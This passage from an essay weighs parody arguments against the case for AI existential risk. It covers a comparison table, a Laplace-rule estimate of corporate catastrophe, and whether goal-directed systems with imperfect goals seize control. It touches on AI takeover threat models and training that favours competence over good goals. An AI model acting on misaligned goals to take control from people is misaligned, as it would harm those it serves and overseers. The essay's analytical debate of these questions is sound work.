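| Joke robot | No: its jokes kill | Only because of the deadly jokes | Yes: the way it kills | None needed |
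| Networks that memorise | Yes for the strict version; less so for the hazy one | Yes, from experiments | Perhaps: training may favour competence but not good goals | Hubinger proposed one, but nobody has measured it |
| Visitors in robes | Only for "I cannot refute it, so I believe it" | Yes, as far as anyone can tell | Yes: people can check some claims about AI | Partly: experiments test some steps but not the whole argument |

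The middle column doesn't show an important difference in how we know these facts. People observe that humans dominate chimpanzees, and no theory about intelligence could make that untrue. The corporations parody relies on the absence of a disaster so far, which is a weaker kind of fact.

Laplace's rule for coins gives a rough idea of how much weaker. The Dutch East India Company, often called the first modern corporation, dates from 1602, so companies have had about 424 years in which to destroy humanity. If we treat each year as a toss of a coin whose bias we don't know, the chance that the next century will also pass safely is

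(424 + 1) ÷ (424 + 100 + 1) ≈ 81%

That leaves a 19% chance that corporations will kill everyone within a hundred years. Hardly anyone believes this, and rightly so. Their disbelief rests less on the 424-year record than on knowing that companies need customers and that their staff would refuse to help. Those are among the relevant differences Grace listed, so a critic who uses them to show that the parody's conclusion is false has also shown how AI might differ from corporations. Grace's complaint still holds, because the risk argument should have mentioned these differences.

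The parody about memorising networks does not have this weakness, because researchers can train a network today and see whether it adds correctly without needing a theory of why it succeeds. In that respect, this parody is the critics' closest match to the chimpanzee comparison.

A critic could strengthen the corporations parody by giving it a conclusion that can be checked against the historical record. If powerful, goal-directed systems with imperfect goals usually take control from those around them, then most of the world's largest companies should already have taken over the countries where they operate. A few companies have ruled territory, but most large ones pay taxes and obey courts, so the conclusion is false.
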